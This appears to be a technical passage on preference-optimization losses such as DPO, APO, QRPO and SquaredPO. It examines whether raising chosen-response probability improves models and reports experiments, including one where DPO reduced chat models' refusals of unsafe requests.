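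Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from differences works for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible labels. Training moves the student's weights toward the better teacher's and away from the worse one's. This helps as long as the errors it introduces don't reinforce the student's existing mistakes too strongly, which they rarely do in high dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the proof doesn't show whether a chosen response should rise in a language model. With only two labels, the chosen one's probability must rise by exactly as much as the rejected one's falls, whereas a language model has many other responses that can gain probability.

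Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Only the two that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion one lowered the trained model's average score. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior. APO-zero is designed for this situation. The quality gap within these pairs may also have been too small. Across the 21 datasets, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off.

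### Stronger and weaker data in other training runs

The QRPO experiments include a similar contrast between Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, and UltraFeedback, whose responses were weaker than the trained models' own. As a baseline, Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned both starting models on the chosen responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

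| Model | Before training | SFT on Magpie-Air | SFT on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 18.1 | 23.0 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27–28 | 25.3 | 13.4 |

Raising the probability of the weaker responses roughly halved both models' win rates. Raising the probability of the stronger responses helped Llama but not Mistral, so again a response was not always worth imitating just because it came from a better model.

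Matrenok and colleagues also tried replacing the responses in each dataset with new samples from the starting model. Most algorithms did best with the new samples on UltraFeedback, but with the original responses on Magpie-Air. Replacing weak responses is therefore an alternative to lowering their probability, though it requires a reward model to label the new ones.

At least one released model was trained with APO on strong data. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes an open 3-billion-parameter model trained on two kinds of preference pairs. The pairs for ordinary answers came from the Tülu 3 preference data. For answers with extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B had also written some of the reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, so SmolLM3 had already learned to imitate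 it to some extent.

The developers didn't specify in the announcement which version of APO they used. The strong chosen responses suggest APO-zero, and the reading note on Hugging Face's training playbook also includes results for APO-zero. Hugging Face found that APO gave better results in internal tests but didn't publish the numbers.

Olmo 3, another family of open models, relied on the choice of rejected responses. RLHF Book's slides on preference data, *from research to practice*, describe its recipe, which combines delta-learning pairs with pairs from a larger pool of models. The developers deliberately included weak models in that pool and used the worst response as the rejected one. The slides present this as a way to fix DPO and describe SmolLM3's data as similar. Both projects widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so it is hard to tell how much SmolLM3 gained from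 the anchor.

The speech experiments by Vu and colleagues used expert speech as the chosen responses, the kind of data APO-zero is meant for. But they left out APO-down, so they don't test the rule for choosing between the two.

### Measuring where the chosen responses stand

The name of the model that wrote a response is a crude guide to its quality. Comparing the response with the trained model's own samples is more direct:

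1. Take a few hundred prompts from the preference data and sample about ten responses to each from the model that will serve as the reference.
2. Score these samples and the chosen response with the same reward model, or with tests if the task has verifiable answers.
3. Calculate the chosen response's quantile among the samples.
4. Compare the results with QRPO's threshold for the planned β.

If most chosen responses are above the threshold, APO-zero is the natural choice. If most are below 0.5, they are worse than the model's typical answer, so the options are to use APO-down or get new responses. Between 0.5 and the threshold, the theory favors lowering them, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule favors raising them, and their on-policy results are mixed. It makes sense to train a small model with each loss and compare the models on validation prompts.

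Ten samples per prompt are enough to measure the average quantile across a dataset. With 500 prompts, the error is only about 0.01. For a single response near 0.77, the error is about 0.13, which is too large for a confident decision. Individual decisions are even harder when β is small. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.95, and a response with a true quantile of 0.9 would often appear to be above it, because it beats all ten samples 35% of the time.

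The error matters for mixed datasets, where some chosen responses are better than the model's and others are worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the version of APO for each pair. A cautious way to do this would be to use APO-zero for pairs clearly above the threshold and APO-down for those clearly below it, and to leave out the uncertain ones or sample more responses for them. The two groups would still affect each other through the model's shared parameters, so it would be worth tracking their chosen rewards separately on held-out pairs. QRPO avoids this hard division by using individual targets.

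A single average can also hide differences between skills. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 1.5-billion-parameter one, its average on general benchmarks rose by 6.2 points, but its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model scored 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks and the smaller one 71.1, so the chosen responses probably came from the worse model on this skill. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, which suggests that the prompts contributed too. Quantiles should therefore be calculated separately for subjects such as math, conversation and safety, with a scoring method that suits each.

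The quality of the pairs needs a separate check, because CLAIR and Stronger Preferred would probably both pass the quantile test, yet only CLAIR worked well with APO-zero. Reading a sample of pairs can show whether the chosen responses are better in substance or mostly different in style. It also helps to compare the contrastive losses with a short SFT run on the chosen responses. If SFT does better, as it did on Stronger Preferred, the rejected responses may be doing more harm than good.

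The right direction also changes as the model improves. Suppose that a chosen response beats 90% of the original model's answers. At β = 0.1 it is above the threshold and should rise. If training reaches QRPO's optimal policy, the share of the new model's answers that this response beats is

(e^(0.9/β) − 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) ≈ 0.37

If the new model becomes the reference for another round, the same response is well below the threshold and should fall. A response would have to beat about 97% of the original model's answers to be above the threshold in the second round. APO-zero can therefore suit a fixed dataset in one round and APO-down in the next, and the quantiles need recalculating whenever the reference model changes. Fresh samples avoid this problem because the best of N samples from the current reference model has an average quantile of N/(N + 1), however strong that model is.

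## Does a higher chosen probability make a better model?

Most upward anchors are based on the assumption that a model gets worse when its chosen responses lose probability. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), for example, describes the joint fall of chosen and rejected rewards as harmful and proposes a loss that raises the chosen reward. The fall in rewards and the damage to the model often appear together, but other changes during training could cause both.

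### Where the lost probability goes

When both responses in a pair lose probability, most of that probability can go to an unrated response that the model already favors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step that lowers its log-probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002, so only the most likely token gains. A chosen token that started at 0.09 would lose probability unless training also raised its score enough to compensate. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable, as it usually is late in DPO training.

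Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In their single-token experiments, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They ran 100 DPO steps per prompt after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs.

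| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space) | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | – |
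| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The opposite answer gained probability only when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The model scores each token z with a vector W_z. Razin and colleagues proved that, apart from a term common to all tokens, the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l), where W_w and W_l are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. When "No" is preferred to "Never", subtracting their vectors removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction need not favor negative answers.

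The harmful shift can be brief. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, the model was again answering no, although the probability of the exact token "No" had collapsed. The probability of the lowercase "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest increases in any run.

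### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues' main evidence of harm comes from training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a small reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals.

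After one epoch of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. The researchers then tried three remedies. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability, in nats.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
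| DPO plus a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses from various models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |

The last row contradicts the assumption behind upward anchors. Gemma's chosen responses lost about three quarters as much log-probability as under ordinary DPO, yet this model refused more often than the model whose chosen responses gained 20.2 nats.

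To select those pairs, Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version of their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If h_w and h_l are the sums of the model's internal representations over the two responses, the basic score is

CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition for displacement, g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖². The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. When such a pair loses probability, other refusals can gain it. When both responses are refusals, lowering their probability can make the model less likely to refuse in general.

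The amount of training differed too. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so one epoch would be a single update, against about a dozen on the full set. The runs on human-labelled responses used a fifth of the learning rate. The experiment shows that displacement can accompany a serious safety failure and that a model can improve despite displacement, but because of these differences it doesn't measure the effect of the level itself. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

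### Why a better model may lower the chosen responses

The RLHF optimum lowers any chosen response whose reward is below β log Z. *From r to Q* (2024) gives another reason to expect a fall. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to imitate the chosen responses perfectly. They are then like samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is

E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

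The right-hand side is never positive, so any change from the reference model lowers the average log-ratio, whether or not it improves the policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy at β = 1 has an average log-ratio of −0.33 over the reference model's responses. A model trained on a finite dataset can still raise the probabilities of the responses it has seen by memorizing them.

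*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a fall in the probability of chosen responses. The researchers fine-tuned 770-million-parameter models on both responses from each pair, then applied the IPO loss either offline, to a fixed dataset, or online, to new samples from the changing policy. The chosen responses in the original dataset lost probability in every run. They lost the most in the offline runs, which also performed worse at a given KL divergence. The online policies still improved because they moved probability to better responses. A model can therefore improve while its chosen probability falls, though these results don't show that the larger offline fall was harmless.

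Raising the probability of the chosen responses also teaches the model their flaws, as happened with supervised fine-tuning on weak UltraFeedback responses. Even when the responses are good, a model that puts more probability on them may write less varied answers.

### Chosen likelihood and win rate

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared likelihood with answer quality across many training runs. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a proprietary dataset, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings each. During training, they measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

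The best models often had a mid-range chosen likelihood. A curve with one bend predicted win probability better than a straight line, cutting the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Combining a high chosen likelihood with a low rejected one didn't reliably give the best results. Models with lower chosen likelihood used a wider variety of phrases across prompts, which Shi and colleagues think helped them generalize, up to a point.

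They also added a likelihood term for the chosen response to DPO, testing four weights and three values of β. Performance barely changed when the term had little effect on the chosen likelihood, but the model could still get worse when the term raised that likelihood.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the likelihood has fallen too far:

- **Falling entropy among the ten most likely next tokens.** Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO and IPO it rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. They interpret the fall as a sign that other tokens have overtaken those in the chosen response.
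- **Falling total probability of those ten tokens.** This happened under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. The model then samples more often from unlikely tokens, which can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer.

Neither sign requires preference labels, so developers could use both to decide when to stop training. But the likelihood curve does not show that a moderate level causes good performance. Chosen likelihood usually falls as training continues, so a model in the middle of the range may have trained for about the right time. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that performance commonly rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimization for DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model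 sizes. The peak that Shi and colleagues found may be the same pattern plotted against a different measure.

### Separating the level from everything else

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary the level while holding the margin or the KL divergence fixed. Without such a control, several effects of an anchor are hard to tell apart.

An anchor changes the effective learning rate. In APO-zero, for example, the gradient on each response starts at half the size of DPO's and then shrinks on a different schedule. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the constant factor, but not the difference in schedule. An anchor can also keep the whole policy closer to the reference model, which helps if ordinary DPO has trained for too long. If the chosen responses are long, raising their probability may also lead to longer answers, which many judges favor. But Shi and colleagues found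 no significant correlation between chosen likelihood and answer length, so length probably doesn't explain their results.

A cleaner test would train one model on the same pairs with several anchors, then compare runs with the same margin on held-out pairs, the same KL divergence, and similar answer lengths. The level could still vary between these runs, because any two long responses account for almost none of the model's total probability.

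The online and offline study comes close to testing this in one respect, since it plots performance against KL divergence. It compares IPO with a loss that imitates the better response in each pair. Imitation worked unusually well offline on the chat comparisons, but online training kept its advantage on the other two datasets. But the imitation loss ignores the rejected response, so the comparison changes much more than the level.

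The closest recent comparison is between DPO and SquaredPO, a loss that Pipano and colleagues designed to resist displacement. DPO gives a response with log-ratio u a score of βu, while SquaredPO gives it

β · u · e^−u

and applies the same loss to the difference between two scores. As a chosen response loses probability, its score falls exponentially, so the loss strongly resists a large drop. The score peaks at u = 1, so the loss also stops rewarding a chosen response once it has gained one nat.

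Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR summaries with both losses. The table shows win rates against the starting model, in percent.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

After one epoch, DPO had already lowered the probability of the chosen responses more than SquaredPO had, but it performed at least as well. The two methods also scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. In later epochs, DPO deteriorated badly while SquaredPO hardly changed.

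The formula suggests a reason for that stability. At the β of 0.01 used in the experiments, SquaredPO reaches a score gap of 7.4 if the rejected response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the chosen response's is unchanged. DPO would need a log-ratio gap of 742 nats to reach the same score gap. SquaredPO can therefore reach a low loss with much smaller changes to the model, and a model that has barely changed would win about half its comparisons with the starting point. Pipano and colleagues did not match the methods on margin or KL divergence, so the results could reflect the smaller changes as much as the higher chosen probability.

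### What an average log-ratio hides

Training software usually reports the chosen responses' average implicit reward. Because a log-ratio adds up changes over every token, a few long responses can dominate that average. For example, if nine 50-token responses each gain 2 nats and one 1,000-token response loses 100, the average change is −8.2 nats, although nine of the ten responses became more probable. If we first divide each change by the response's length, the average is +0.026 nats per token.

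Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of log-probabilities before and after DPO and found that it changed unevenly. The region of highest likelihood shrank sharply and some lower regions grew, while the overall average fell. Pipano and colleagues report the median as well as the mean, and their histograms show that the most extreme falls under DPO were absent under SquaredPO. The median and the share of chosen responses whose probability rose would show much of what the mean leaves out, especially if developers calculate them separately for short and long responses.

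None of these statistics shows which other responses gained probability. In the OLMo example, the probability of "No" collapsed both when the model was switching to "Yes" and when it was switching to a lowercase "no". Distinguishing these cases requires sampling and scoring the model's answers or inspecting its likely next tokens.

### One right answer or many good ones

Theory gives a clearer direction for math than for chat. Suppose that correct solutions have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the reference model solves a problem with probability p. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal log-ratio of every correct solution is

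−log(p + (1 − p) · e^(−1/β))

If the model solves a problem with probability p < 1, every correct solution should become more probable, whoever wrote it. The rise in log-probability should be small. At β = 0.1, it is about 1.2 nats if the model already solves the problem 30% of the time, and 0.1 nats if it solves it 90% of the time. But in open-ended chat, rewards come in degrees, and a good chosen response can still have a reward below β log Z.

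*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to hurt math and reasoning, and notes that displacement can do more damage where only a few responses are correct. The math results for calibrated DPO and NCA also favor losses that raise the chosen response's probability. But the exact wording of the chosen solution can become less likely while other correct solutions become more likely. Accuracy can also rise without strong solutions to imitate. Geng and colleagues improved the Tülu model's GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points using chosen responses from a Llama model that scored lower than Tülu on that test.

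Shi and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. On two sets of factual questions, models with higher chosen likelihood gave more accurate answers, while on open-ended prompts, models in the middle of the range did best. The models with the highest likelihood may also have changed least during training and so forgotten fewer facts.

For general preference data, the quality of the chosen responses may matter more than how far their probability rises. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) paired the lowest-quality rejected responses with increasingly good chosen ones, and performance improved on every benchmark. When it kept the best chosen responses and varied the rejected ones, performance followed no consistent trend. Both changes alter the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the gap alone doesn't explain the different results. The gains came from ordinary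 DPO, with no anchor to raise the chosen responses' probability. If a chat dataset's chosen responses are mediocre, replacing them with better ones is a better first step than adding an upward anchor.
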